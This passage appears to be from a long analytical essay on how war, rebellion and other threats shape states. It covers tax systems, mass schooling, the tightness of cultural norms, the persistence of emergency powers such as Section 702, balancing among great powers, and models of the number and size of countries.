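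Like Carneiro's count of polities, Abramson's results give every state equal weight, so the median size can fall even while most of the land passes to a few large powers. Many of the smallest states also belonged to the Holy Roman Empire, and they may have survived more because of its institutions and their neighbours' rivalries than because of their own strength. Tilly allowed for this when he wrote of Italian city-states' "perilous survival in the interstices of great powers". The 1790 end date also matters, because within twenty years the wars of the French Revolution and Napoleon had eliminated most of the small German states. Abramson limits his argument to the period before mass conscription, when wealth could still buy soldiers.

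*War Did Make States* (2023) defends Tilly by analysing the European system as a whole, individual states and pairs of states. It concludes that warfare played a crucial role in territorial expansion both before and after the French Revolution. This is compatible with much of what Abramson found, because war can explain the growth of large states such as France even if it does not explain the survival of small ones such as Nassau.

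### Schools and the fear of revolt

Mass schooling is a better test than taxation of whether security demands standardise norms, because a national school system can give millions of children the same language, textbooks and moral lessons. In 1794 the Abbé Grégoire told France's revolutionary assembly that no more than about three million people in the country spoke French properly.

*Education and military rivalry* (Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues, 2019) covers European countries over about 150 years and a large set of countries since the Second World War. In both samples, governments invested more in education when they faced military threats. Democracies tended to invest less overall but responded more strongly to threats. The usual explanation is that governments wanted capable and patriotic soldiers.

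The political scientist Agustina Paglayan thinks rulers were often more afraid of their own people than of foreign enemies. She assembled primary enrolment rates for 40 countries in Europe and Latin America between 1828 and 2015, and compared 23 that had civil wars with countries that had not. Twelve of the wars took place under non-democratic governments. In those countries, an average of 20 per cent of children aged 5 to 14 were in primary school before the war. Twenty years later, enrolment was 11.2 percentage points higher than the comparison countries' trend implied. Enrolment in the two groups had followed similar paths before the wars. Banking crises had no such effect, so a general response to crisis is an unlikely explanation. However, civil wars often coincide with other upheavals, and enrolment also depends on whether parents want to send their children.

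Her study of Chile is more persuasive because it also covers where the schools were built and what they taught. Bills for a national school system failed in 1843 and 1849. In 1859 rebels in the northern mining province of Atacama raised a popular army that at first outnumbered the government's forces four to one. After defeating them, President Manuel Montt told Congress that public disorder was rooted in ignorance and that its most urgent task was to create schools to correct the masses' "bad habits". The law of 1860 established a national curriculum, state training for teachers and central inspection.

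Over the following years, the government expanded schooling most in Atacama. Paglayan estimates that the province would have had 26 per cent fewer schools without the rebellion. Schooling did not expand comparably in neighbouring Coquimbo, which had the same mining economy but where the government had put down the rebels easily. The new schools do not look like a concession to the rebels, who wanted the Church out of state affairs, because the curriculum required Christian doctrine. Higher revenue does not explain the expansion either, since national revenue fell between 1859 and 1864.

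Frederick II made rural schooling compulsory in Prussia in 1763, just as the Seven Years War ended, which is why Prussia is the standard example of schools built for military rivalry. But he had approved similar plans in 1754, before that war and after a series of peasant revolts. France passed its first major primary school law in 1833, at a time of international peace but soon after serious riots.

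In other cases, the foreign and domestic threats are impossible to separate. France lost a war to Prussia in 1870–71 and fought a bloody uprising in Paris in 1871, and a decade later it made primary schooling free and compulsory. Both explanations are probably right about some countries. The evidence better supports the domestic explanation for why governments made obedience so prominent in lessons. That explanation also fits Latin America, where only about a quarter of wars between 1810 and 1900 were between states.

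Civil war does not always have this effect. Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools*, a review of Paglayan's later book, notes that the American Civil War did not lead to comparable state school-building and that the United States never adopted a national curriculum. Most white men there could already vote when the movement for public schools took off in the 1830s.

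If Paglayan is right, schooling is a case where a demand for security led to uniform norms, but the demand came from governments, which saw the people of Atacama as the danger. She leaves open whether the lessons worked. Enrolment rates don't measure whether pupils came to share the values in their textbooks, and some pupils may have used their literacy to organise against the state.

### Latin America and Africa

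Latin American governments also fought foreign wars, yet most did not develop strong tax systems. In *Blood and Debt* (2002), the sociologist Miguel Centeno argues that they had easier ways to pay, such as borrowing abroad, printing money and taxing goods at the ports, none of which required officials in every village. Victory could even weaken the tax system. Chile captured rich nitrate fields from Peru and Bolivia in the war of 1879–84, and the export duties allowed it to abolish most of its internal taxes.

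This reveals a gap in the argument that war leads to uniform rule. In Gennaioli and Voth's model, rulers must pay for war with taxes they have taken over from local lords. They argue that letting rulers borrow would make little difference because lenders lend against future taxes. But if the revenue from one customs house can secure the loan, money can decide a war without giving anyone a reason to centralise control of the countryside.

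The political scientist Jeffrey Herbst makes a different argument in *States and Power in Africa* (2000). Land was plentiful and people scarce, so precolonial rulers fought mainly over people and tribute. Colonial powers then drew borders they seldom had to defend against each other. In 1964 the newly independent states agreed to keep those borders, and other governments generally recognised whoever held the capital. A ruler could therefore neglect remote provinces without much risk of losing them to a neighbour.

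In the model, θ was low because conquest was unlikely, and c was high because distant, thinly populated areas were expensive to govern. Many African governments did face rebellions, which on Paglayan's theory might have led them to build schools, but the theory applies only to governments that can afford schools and expect to last long enough to benefit from them.

The agreement on borders resembles one in Europe that *Economic Foundations of the Territorial State System* (Acharya and Lee 2018) describes. The paper models territorial states as a cartel whose rulers respect one another's borders to avoid competing for subjects and to keep taxes high. In Africa, on Herbst's account, respect for borders removed one of the main reasons to collect taxes in the countryside.

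## How threats tighten norms and enlarge emergency powers

Governments used schools to impose shared norms, but people also enforce norms on one another. Gelfand (2011), in *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures*, calls a culture tight if it has many strong norms and tolerates little deviance, and loose if its norms are weak and it tolerates a wide range of behaviour. She proposes that threats make cultures tighter.

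Suppose the households of a village take turns to maintain a dyke. In a dry year, a household that skips its turn does little harm, and the neighbours may say nothing. When the river is high, one neglected stretch could flood the whole village. Under such a threat, cooperation matters more and deviance does more harm, so people have more reason to punish deviance. The theory applies to hunger, disease and overcrowding as well as to invasion and natural disasters.

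### How punishment could spread

Roos, Gelfand and colleagues (2015), in *Societal threat and cultural variation in the strength of social norms*, built a computer model to find out whether threat alone could make punishment more common. Its simulated people, or agents, live on a grid of 50 by 50 sites, where each site has four neighbours. Each round has these steps:

1. A newcomer with a random strategy appears on an empty site.
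2. Every agent receives an income of 30 points minus the level of threat, which usually lies between 0 and 30.
3. Agents play a game with their neighbours in which each can pay one point into a pool. The pool triples and everyone gets an equal share, including those who paid nothing. An agent gets back less than a point from its own payment, so it does better by letting the others pay.
4. After each game, an agent can spend half a point to take one and a half points from another player.
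5. Agents with more points are more likely to place a copy of themselves on an empty site next door. Roos and colleagues interpret this as people imitating those who do well.
6. Each agent has a one in ten chance of switching to a random strategy and a one in ten chance of dying.

Some agents always contribute to the pool, some never do, and opportunists contribute only if the group has more agents who punish free-riders than who punish contributors. An agent may also punish everybody or nobody.

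The result depends on the formula that turns points into a chance of reproducing:

Chance = 1 − e^(−0.1 × points)

Under this formula an extra point helps a poor agent much more than a rich one. Roos and colleagues illustrate this with a second game, which rewards agents for making the same choice as their partner, like drivers keeping to the same side of the road. An agent earns 8 points if its four partners all follow the norm and about 4 if they choose at random. At a threat level of 10, its income is 20, so its total is 28 with the norm (a 94 per cent chance of reproducing) and 24 without it (91 per cent). At a threat level of 32, its total is 6 with the norm (45 per cent) and 2 without it (18 per cent). The four extra points therefore raise the agent's chance of reproducing by 3 percentage points at the lower threat level and more than double it at the higher one.

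In a model by Roos and colleagues, agents who punish free-riders do well under high threat because they make the opportunists around them contribute. Clusters of punishers and contributors earn more than other agents and spread across most of the grid. Under low threat, nearly everyone reproduces at the same rate, so the clusters have little advantage. When the researchers removed punishment, only about half of all actions were cooperative.

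They also changed the level of threat partway through two runs. Norms strengthened rapidly when the threat rose from 5 to 25, and weakened somewhat more slowly when it fell back.

This mechanism can increase conformity pressure without centralisation. It needs neither a ruler nor a war between groups, unlike the competition between societies that Turchin describes. It also does not make societies more alike. In the driving game, keeping left and keeping right are equally good and chance decides which becomes the norm, so two threatened populations can end up punishing opposite behaviour.

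The model assumes that a threat reduces everyone's income but leaves the benefits of cooperation intact. A drought that ruined both the common field and the private gardens might weaken the norm of working on the field. Each game also has only one norm, so the model cannot show whether people who fear a flood become stricter about anything besides dykes.

### The 33-nation study

Between 2000 and 2003, Gelfand and her colleagues surveyed 6,823 people, about half of them students, in 33 nations, counting Hong Kong and the former East and West Germany separately. Respondents rated six statements, such as "People in this country almost always comply with social norms", and the researchers corrected for differences in how people use rating scales. Tightness scores ran from 1.6 in Ukraine to 12.3 in Pakistan, with 5.1 for the United States and 8.6 for Japan.

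Respondents also rated how appropriate 12 kinds of behaviour, including arguing, eating and flirting, would be in 15 situations, such as at a bank, at a funeral or in a park. People in tighter nations thought fewer kinds of behaviour acceptable (a correlation of 0.55), which suggests that the six statements measure something about daily life.

The researchers then compared tightness with records of past threats and with present institutions, allowing for national wealth:

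| Measure | Correlation with tightness |
|---|---|
| Population density in 1500 | 0.77 |
| Food deprivation | 0.52 |
| Floods, cyclones and droughts | 0.47 |
| Territorial threats from neighbours, 1918–2001 | 0.41 |
| Past prevalence of disease | 0.36 |
| Autocratic rule | 0.47 |
| Keeping the death penalty | 0.60 |

All 19 measures of threat in the article correlate with tightness in the predicted direction, although many of them, such as food supply and child mortality, are also correlated with one another. Territorial threats, the measure most relevant to security, have a modest correlation with tightness and account for about 17 per cent of the variation that wealth does not explain. Israel is among the loosest nations, scoring 3.1 compared with Norway's 9.5, although it has fought several wars with its neighbours.

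The largest correlation, 0.77 for population density in 1500, is less impressive than it looks because it seems to rest on only about a dozen nations. Gelfand and her colleagues report a p-value of 0.01, but with all 33 nations a correlation that large would arise by chance less than once in a million times.

More generally, nations are not independent cases. Statisticians call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who pointed out in the 1880s that societies may share customs because they share ancestors or borrowed from each other. The four tightest nations in the study are Pakistan, Malaysia, India and Singapore. Pakistan and India were under one government until 1947, and Singapore was part of Malaysia until 1965, so counting them as four separate confirmations overstates the evidence for the theory. The three loosest, Ukraine, Estonia and Hungary, had all left communist rule about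 a decade before the survey, and that upheaval may have weakened their norms regardless of the threats they had faced.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. An autocratic government may both enforce strict norms and quarrel with its neighbours. Gelfand and her colleagues say that the relationships probably run both ways and that their samples are not representative of each nation.

Comparisons between other kinds of society offer some support. In *Tight and Loose Cultures*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist, Gelfand reports that the American states with the most disasters and disease are the tightest, and that the principle also holds among 186 pre-industrial societies. The pre-industrial sample is especially useful because anthropologists chose its societies partly to reduce Galton's problem. But it still compares different places at one time, while the theory is about how a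 society changes when danger comes.

### Tests over time

Jackson, Gelfand and colleagues (2019), in *The loosening of American culture over 200 years*, tried to track one culture over time. They counted words connected with following rules, and words connected with avoiding them, such as "freedom" and "choose", in American books from 1800 to 2000. The first group became less common and the second more common. According to the University of Maryland, where Gelfand worked, other indicators showed the same trend: Congress passed fewer laws, the Supreme Court heard fewer cases, and swearing increased in films and on television.

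Some of these indicators are poor measures of how strict a society is. Congress passes fewer laws than it once did, but many are much longer, and federal agencies now issue thousands of pages of rules. Koplenig and Wolfer (2022) argue in *Both the validity of the cultural tightness index and the association with creativity and order* that the evidence for the index is spurious. Any two series that drift steadily for two centuries will correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated. Koplenig and Wolfer take no position on whether American culture loosened.

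If American norms did loosen over this period, the tightening effect of war cannot have accumulated much, because the period included a civil war, two world wars and the whole of the Cold War. The book data end in 2000, and Gelfand told the University of Maryland that the trend might since have reversed.

The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a much better test, because researchers had surveyed people in 43 countries between April and December 2019 and could repeat the survey from March to July 2020. Andrighetto, Szekely and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed answers from 30,431 people across both surveys. They had publicly recorded a prediction that tightness would rise.

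The tightness of norms fell slightly, from 1.90 to 1.81 on a scale based on the same six statements. It did not change significantly in 35 countries, fell in seven and rose in one. Countries where people were more afraid of the virus loosened a little more, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. People also reported punishing norm-breakers slightly less often. Norms about stealing from a shared supply or listening to music at a funeral did not change consistently.

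Hand-washing norms did change. From a list of six occasions, such as before a meal or after shaking hands, respondents selected those when people should wash their hands. The average number selected rose from 4.07 to 4.50, with increases in 41 of the 42 countries that had usable data. The increase was greater where people were more afraid, but unrelated to how strict the government's restrictions were.

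Other studies of the pandemic had similar results. *Evidence from 43 countries that disease leaves cultures unchanged in the short-term* reports that individualism, traditionalism and other broad features of culture remained stable while hygiene norms strengthened. According to *Descriptive norms caused increases in mask wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a norm of mask wearing emerged in the United States and then fluctuated as the pandemic went on. In the short run, then, the threat tightened the norms that people thought would protect them and left most others unchanged.

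Andrighetto and colleagues still think the theory is probably right about the long run. Cultures may need more than a few months to change, or each kind of threat may tighten the norms relevant to it, so that a society facing many kinds of danger eventually becomes strict about many things. People were also meeting less often, which gave them fewer occasions to punish anybody. Slow cultural change, however, is hard to reconcile with the rapid tightening in the model, and threat-specific tightening gives a much weaker reason to expect general conformity. A society that mainly fears disease might become strict about hygiene and remain relaxed about dress, religion and politics.

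### National values since 1981

None of these studies shows whether norms around the world are becoming more alike. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, examined this using World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. For each of 40 values, they measured the spread of national averages in each round of the survey. The spread increased for 27 values.

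The spread in answers grew most on questions about tolerance and obedience. It grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42 per cent on whether obedience is an important quality in children. When the survey first reached Australia and Pakistan, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis chose obedience. In the latest round, 18 per cent of Australians and 49 per cent of Pakistanis did.

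Because the survey added countries over time, Jackson and Medvedev also compared 33 countries with data for each of three decades. Those countries' values moved apart between the 1990s and the 2000s, but the differences did not change significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s. Divergence may therefore have slowed or stopped. Values converged within regions. The association between geographic closeness and similar values rose from 0.16 in the first round to 0.35 in the seventh.

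Canada and Hong Kong both became more accepting of homosexuality between 2000 and 2020, but the gap between them grew by half. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Income per person doubled in both places over the same period, from about $25,000 to $50,000. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that prosperity and security lead people to care less about obedience and more about self-expression. If that were true everywhere, values should have converged as poorer countries became richer.

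These data describe attitudes, and someone who thinks divorce is wrong may not want to punish a divorced neighbour. They also do not measure threats, so they cannot show whether danger makes countries' norms more similar. They do show that values did not generally converge over four decades of trade, travel and shared media.

### The ratchet and displacement effects

Neighbours can stop enforcing a norm without anyone deciding that they should, but a legal power usually continues until a legislature repeals it or it expires. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the American economist Robert Higgs argued that this makes government grow in steps, a pattern he called the ratchet effect. In a crisis the public demands action and the government takes new powers. Afterwards it gives up most of them but does not return to its earlier size.

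Higgs argued that some powers remain because officials and businesses come to depend on them, courts set precedents by approving them, and the public gets used to them. He also warned against measuring government only by its spending. A state that conscripts soldiers and fixes prices has a great deal of power, but much of the cost never appears in its budget.

The United States gave up some wartime powers quickly. The federal government took over the railways in December 1917 and returned them to their owners in 1920. But the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 stayed in force, and in March 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt relied on it to close every bank in the country during a financial panic.

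The British economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman had made a related argument about spending in *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961). In normal times, they argued, government spending is limited by the taxes voters consider tolerable. A great war makes people accept higher taxes, and afterwards the government can use part of the money for civilian purposes. They called this the displacement effect. War may also expose problems that people had overlooked. In 1939, for example, families in the English countryside took in evacuated children and saw how poor many of them were.

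British public spending looks like a staircase, as these rounded figures show:

| Period | Public spending as a share of national income |
|---|---|
| 1913 | About 12% |
| 1918 | About 50% |
| Mid-1920s | About 24% |
| 1938 | About 30% |
| Peak of the Second World War | Over 60% |
| Mid-1950s | About 37% |

Peacock and Wiseman also described a long shift of spending from local authorities to central government. But the spending figures exaggerate how much new government activity each war left behind, because interest on war debt took a large share of spending in the 1920s and Britain was rearming by 1938.

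The main statistical difficulty is working out what Britain would have spent without the wars. In 1967 the economist Shibshankar Gupta compared how public spending related to national income before and after major upheavals in several countries. He found upward shifts after the world wars, but also during the Depression in the United States and Canada, so other kinds of crisis may have similar effects. Richard Bird objected a few years later that spending was already on a rising trend. A war could push spending above that trend for a while, and the trend could then explain why spending never returned to its old level.

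Karen Rasler and William Thompson (1985) used much longer series for Britain, France, the United States and Japan. They found lasting increases in spending mainly after the largest wars between great powers, while lesser wars usually had temporary effects. This supports displacement in a limited form. Sweden stayed neutral in both world wars, though it rearmed. Its public spending still grew enormously over the twentieth century, and by the 1980s it took a larger share of national income than Britain's. A country could evidently build a large state without fighting, although war may have determined when British spending rose.

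### Surveillance after September 2001

After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly allowed the National Security Agency to intercept some Americans' international communications without court orders. The press revealed the programme in 2005. In 2008 Congress gave much of this surveillance a legal basis in Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. The agencies also collect messages Americans exchange with those foreigners, and the FBI can search these messages.

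Congress has always given Section 702 an expiry date, as NEPM's *Why Congress is fighting over a central tool of American surveillance* (2026) notes. It renewed the law in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026), complains that a temporary counterterrorism power is now also used for drug enforcement and cybersecurity. The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, according to McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*.

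Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, the day after the House of Representatives rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198 (IBTimes UK, *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*). The Secretary of Homeland Security had warned that the terrorist threat was "the highest it's ever been" (Tuccille, 2026, *Congress Should Be in No Rush To Renew FISA's Section 702*). But many members of both parties wanted to require the FBI to get a warrant before searching Americans' messages, and Democrats did not trust the acting head of national intelligence.

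The surveillance continued after the law lapsed because a court approves the programme each year, and Congress had provided that an approval remains valid even if the law expires. The latest approval runs until 17 March 2027. The new director of national intelligence has testified that the lapse caused no substantial fall in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. By late November 2026, Congress had not agreed on a renewal. The House passed one in April that would last until 2029, but the Senate voted 52 to 47 in June against considering it.

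Another surveillance power did shrink. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the September 11 attacks, included a provision that the government secretly used to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed this in 2013. Congress banned the bulk collection in 2015 and let the provision expire in 2020.

### Why pandemic restrictions ended

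The Covid restrictions of 2020 affected daily life far more than any surveillance law. Governments, often copying one another, closed schools and shops and told people to stay at home. Nearly all of these rules ended within about three years. England lifted its last domestic restrictions in February 2022, and most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired a month later. China dropped most of its controls in December 2022, shortly after widespread protests.

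Visible burdens help explain why these powers ended and Section 702 lasted. Expiry dates do not, because the Coronavirus Act and Section 702 both had them. A café owner knew what a closure cost, as did the treasury that had to compensate her, but few people know whether an analyst has read their messages. The collection of telephone records continued while it was secret and ended two years after Snowden exposed it. Britain's wartime identity cards, which the government kept after 1945, ended in a similar way. In 1950 a motorist named Clarence Willcock refused to show his card to a policeman. The judges who heard his appeal criticised the police for routinely demanding cards, and the government abolished the cards in 1952.

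Airport security is an exception. Everyone who flies sees it and many dislike it, yet it has lasted for 25 years. But the burden on each passenger is small, and the threat has no agreed end. People could watch hospital admissions fall and decide that the pandemic emergency was over, whereas a year without a hijacking may mean either that the danger has passed or that the screening works. In the United States, a permanent agency with tens of thousands of employees also carries out the screening, while no comparable organisation existed to keep cafés closed during the pandemic.

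Emergency powers therefore seem most likely to last when most people hardly notice the burden, nobody can say when the threat is over, and an organisation has come to depend on the powers. These cases are too few to show which condition matters most, but they suggest that the severity of a measure is a poor guide to how long it will last.

A government can also keep its emergency powers by declaring a new emergency. Hungary's government ruled partly by decree under a pandemic state of emergency. In May 2022, as it was about to end, parliament amended the constitution to allow a state of emergency because of a war in a neighbouring country. The government declared one the same day, citing the war in Ukraine.

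## Why insecurity can also keep the world divided

Fear of attack often gives a government more power over its own citizens, but it also makes that government resist any higher authority. When one state looks strong enough to conquer the rest, the others may arm or ally against it, which political scientists call balancing. England, the Dutch Republic and the Austrian Habsburgs feared that Louis XIV of France would dominate Europe. Largely for that reason, they fought him in two long wars between 1688 and 1714, and Europe stayed divided.

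Realists see world politics mainly as a struggle among states for power and security. According to Victoria Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, they expect bids for domination to fail because other states balance against the would-be dominator, by arming or forming alliances, and because expansion gets harder the further it goes. Armies lose strength as they move away from home, and conquered peoples often resist.

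Hui thinks realists trust balancing too much. A state that resists spends money and loses soldiers, but its resistance also protects other states, so each is tempted to leave the fighting to others. A threatened state can also stay neutral, join the stronger side for a share of the spoils, or submit. Suppose a state with 200,000 soldiers faces four neighbours with 100,000 each. Together the neighbours outnumber it two to one. But if it attacks them one at a time and absorbs each defeated army, it meets the last with 500,000 soldiers against 100,000.

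### Oceans and long-range weapons

In *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, published in The National Interest, the realist John Mearsheimer argues that great powers fear one another because they have nobody to protect them if they are attacked, so each would be safest as the only great power. He thinks a state can achieve this only in its own region, so insecurity doesn't lead to a single world empire. Sending and supplying an army across the Atlantic or Pacific to subdue another great power is too difficult, and nationalism makes hostile countries very hard to rule.

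The United States dominates the Western Hemisphere, and Mearsheimer counts five failed attempts to dominate Europe or Asia, from Napoleon's France to the Soviet Union. A state that dominates its own region tries to stop others from doing the same, since rivals that are busy with their neighbours cannot interfere in its region. Mearsheimer credits the United States with a key role in defeating all four twentieth-century attempts.

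*Mearsheimer's World* (Snyder 2002), a review of the book that sets out the theory, notes one exception that Mearsheimer allows: a state could achieve global hegemony if it could devastate its rivals without fear of retaliation. The review also questions whether great powers want as much power as Mearsheimer believes. Kenneth Waltz, another leading realist, started from similar assumptions but thought that states usually stop seeking power once they have enough to feel safe. If Waltz is right, the world also stays divided because few governments want to rule it.

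Jebari and Adler reply that the oceans are a weaker barrier than they used to be. The British Empire came closest to global hegemony but struggled to exert decisive military control over major powers far from Europe. A future hegemon would have nuclear-powered fleets, satellites, long-endurance drones and cyber weapons.

Their reply is convincing about attacking distant countries but much less convincing about ruling them. The United States supplied an army in Afghanistan for twenty years and could bomb any part of the country, yet the Taliban returned to power in 2021. Long-range weapons also help defenders. North Korea could never land an army in California, but its missiles give an American president a reason not to invade.

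Mearsheimer's geographical argument also applies only to conquest, but Jebari and Adler's forecast includes peaceful routes, such as Daniel Deudney's proposal for shared control of nuclear weapons.

Mearsheimer's history gives a reason to doubt that balancing would work worldwide. Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union each tried to dominate a region, and the United States helped to stop them from outside it. A state that tried to dominate the whole world would face no outside power.

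### Why China united and Europe did not

In *Rethinking the Dynamics of International Politics in Early Modern Europe*, Hui (2010) compares Europe between 1495 and 1815 with China between 656 and 221 BCE. Both had frequent wars, decaying feudal ties and sovereign states that allied against one another, but Hui calls the results exact opposites. European states usually survived losing a war. After defeating Napoleon in 1815, for example, the victors left France with roughly its 1790 borders. In China, the state of Qin conquered its six remaining rivals between 230 and 221 BCE.

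Hui argues that states seeking domination can overcome balancing with divide-and-conquer diplomacy, deceit and what she calls self-strengthening reforms. In the fourth century BCE, the Qin minister Shang Yang put appointed officials in charge of the countryside, registered households for tax and conscription, and awarded ranks for success in battle. He also grouped families and punished them for failing to report one another's crimes. Preparing for war thus centralised the state and put harsh pressure on people to conform.

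Qin's rivals formed alliances, but the alliances did not hold together. In 284 BCE, after Qi, the strongest state in the east, had annexed a neighbour, a coalition that included Qin crushed it. This was successful balancing, but it left one of the few states that could have stopped Qin unable to do so. Qi later stood aside while Qin conquered the other states, then became the last to surrender.

European rulers more often hired mercenaries, borrowed from bankers and sold government offices. These methods raised armies quickly but left much of the power with contractors, lenders and office-holders. In Hui's view, rulers who build their own administration can expand more easily because they can supply distant campaigns and hold what they conquer.

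We can easily call a reform self-strengthening once we know who won. Europe's balancing also nearly failed. Prussia stayed neutral from 1795 to 1806 while France defeated Austria in three wars, and the great powers combined effectively against Napoleon only after he lost most of an army in Russia. Slightly different decisions might have produced a European empire, at least for a time.

Qin gave its new empire a single script and uniform weights and measures. Its centralised bureaucracy made it the world's pioneer in state administration, according to Broadstreet's *Why War Didn't Make the Chinese State*. The dynasty fell after fifteen years, but the Han dynasty soon reunited the country and kept much of Qin's administration. Hui's account of Qin's rise does not explain why China kept reuniting over the next two thousand years.

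The historian Walter Scheidel finds that East Asia had a single dominant power in 68 per cent of the years between 220 BCE and 1875, while Europe had a balanced system in 98 per cent of the years he compares (figures quoted by Marginal Revolution, *Escape from Rome*, 2019). In his book *Escape from Rome* (2020), Scheidel attributes the difference partly to coastlines, mountain ranges, large flood plains and the steppe. It was relatively easy for armies to cross the plains of northern China and for officials to collect grain there, whereas seas and mountains divided western Europe.

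Mounted nomads from the steppe threatened China's northern frontier but seldom reached western Europe. A severe threat from one direction can favour a single large state, because the small states nearest the danger lack the resources to defend the frontier alone, and those behind them benefit without contributing. If threats come from several directions, separate states may do better, each guarding its own side.

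The northern threat explains China's later reunifications better than the first. The Xiongnu, the first great confederation of steppe nomads on China's border, formed around 209 BCE, after Qin had unified China. Hui's theory fits Qin's victory better, and the two explanations are compatible. The northern threat also sometimes united China through conquest rather than a demand for protection, as when the Mongols and the Manchus conquered the country and ruled it.

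Two regions cannot establish a general rule, but other cases also count against the idea that states reliably balance against a power that threatens to dominate them. Hui's *How Tilly's State Formation Paradigm is Revolutionizing the Study of Chinese State-making* cites a study of eight historical systems of states, including those of ancient India, Greece and the Middle East, which found weak balancing in all eight. The study's editors concluded that international systems generally mix anarchy with hierarchy. Fear of conquest can therefore preserve many states, as it did in Europe, but a determined conqueror can defeat them all if they are divided.

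### Danger and the size of countries

Balancing can explain why there is more than one state, but not why there are two hundred rather than twenty. The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore treat country size as a trade-off. A larger country can spread the cost of government and defence over more people, but those people differ more in what they want from government.

A simplified version, which is not their published model, shows the reasoning. Let s be a country's share of the world's population. Defence costs each person k/s, because a larger population shares the bill, and k rises with danger. Suppose people's preferences lie evenly along a line and each government chooses rules that suit the middle of its country. The average citizen is then s/4 away from the rules he would prefer. If a measures how much people mind this distance, the average cost of living under rules made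 for others is as/4. The total cost per person is:

k/s + as/4

This is lowest when:

s = 2√(k/a)

With a = 4 and k = 0.01, the best size is 0.1, so the world has ten countries. If danger raises k to 0.04, the best size doubles to 0.2 and the number of countries falls to five. Staying at the old size would then cost each citizen 0.5, compared with 0.4 at the new size.

*Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 2000) models defence spending as something voters choose once they know their country's borders, rather than as a fixed cost. The fixed cost in the model, K, is that of running a government. People meet at random in pairs to divide resources worth 2e. Compatriots always share equally, while foreigners come into conflict with probability p. In a conflict, each person's share depends on his country's defence spending relative to the other's.

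If all countries are the same size, they spend the same amount and everyone still receives an equal share. The spending is pure waste, but a country that stopped alone would lose every conflict. Defence costs each person:

(1 − s) × pe/2

People in larger countries pay less because they meet fewer foreigners, and in a single world country the cost would be zero. Borders change only if a majority agrees in every country affected. The number of countries is then approximately:

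√((g − pe) / 2K)

Here g measures how much people dislike being far from their government. Suppose, for illustration, that g and e are both 100 and K is 0.5. The formula then gives ten countries if conflict never happens, five if p is 0.75 and two if p is 0.96.

A safer world can also have more conflict. If p falls from 0.96 to 0.84, the two countries become four, and the share of meetings that are between foreigners rises from half to three quarters. The share of meetings that end in conflict rises from 48 to 63 per cent, and defence spending per person rises from 24 to 31.5. In this example, the effect occurs only when p is very high, and further falls below about 0.85 reduce conflict.

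Alesina and Spolaore also used computer simulations to study secession without the rest of the country's consent. When the risk of conflict (p) was lower, regions wanted to leave countries they would otherwise have stayed in. Greater safety should therefore make regions more willing to secede, perhaps even from a world state.

Later versions relax some assumptions. *Conflict, defense spending, and the number of nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 2006) examines dictatorships as well as democracies. *War, peace, and the size of countries* (Alesina and Spolaore, 2005) allows peaceful bargaining and finds that clearer international "property rights" may lead countries to break up and result in more local conflicts.

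The two economists also argue that democracy produces countries smaller than the best size. According to a review from the Independent Institute, this result depends on their simplifying assumptions, and the opposite follows if the disadvantages of distance rise steeply enough for people at the edges. The link between danger and country size seems more robust, since Spolaore found a similar one in a model where self-interested rulers draw the borders.

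A more serious limitation is that the 2000 model rules out conflict within countries. A minority that fears its own government may want to leave no matter how dangerous the outside world is. The model also leaves out ethnic minorities, since it assumes that people who live near each other want similar things.

### New states since 1945

The United Nations had 51 members in 1945, 154 in 1980, 159 in 1990 and 185 in 1994, and it now has 193. Membership exaggerates the growth in the number of states, because some existing states, including Japan and Italy, joined late. But most of the new members were newly independent, and most joined during the Cold War. If the danger of war between the superpowers determined the size of countries, fewer new ones should have appeared in that period.

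Decolonisation is better explained by the weakness of the European colonial powers after the Second World War, independence movements that made colonies expensive to hold, and criticism of colonial rule from both superpowers. In 1960 the United Nations General Assembly declared that all peoples had a right to self-determination. Alesina and Spolaore's model assumes that nobody can be forced to belong to a country, which was false of colonies. Most colonial subjects had never chosen an empire for protection, so we can infer little from their departure about whether they felt safer.

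The break-ups of the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia fit the model much better, because they came as the Cold War ended. But Alesina and Spolaore designed the model to be consistent with these events, so the break-ups are not an independent test of it. The Communist parties that had held all three countries together were also losing power, and the new borders mostly followed those of existing republics. East and West Germany, by contrast, united just as the danger receded. Eritrea and South Sudan became independent after decades of civil war, so safety can hardly explain their secession.

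Freer trade is another rival explanation for the growing number of states. A small country with access to foreign markets has less need for a large home market. Trade barriers fell over much of the same period in which states multiplied, so trade could account for some of the increase even if the danger of war had not changed.

Alliances let countries share the cost of defence without merging. Iceland has no army, yet it was a founding member of NATO in 1949. Finland and Sweden joined NATO after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and neither proposed to merge with a neighbour. Separatists understand this too. The Scottish National Party dropped its long-standing opposition to NATO membership in 2012, two years before Scotland's independence referendum.

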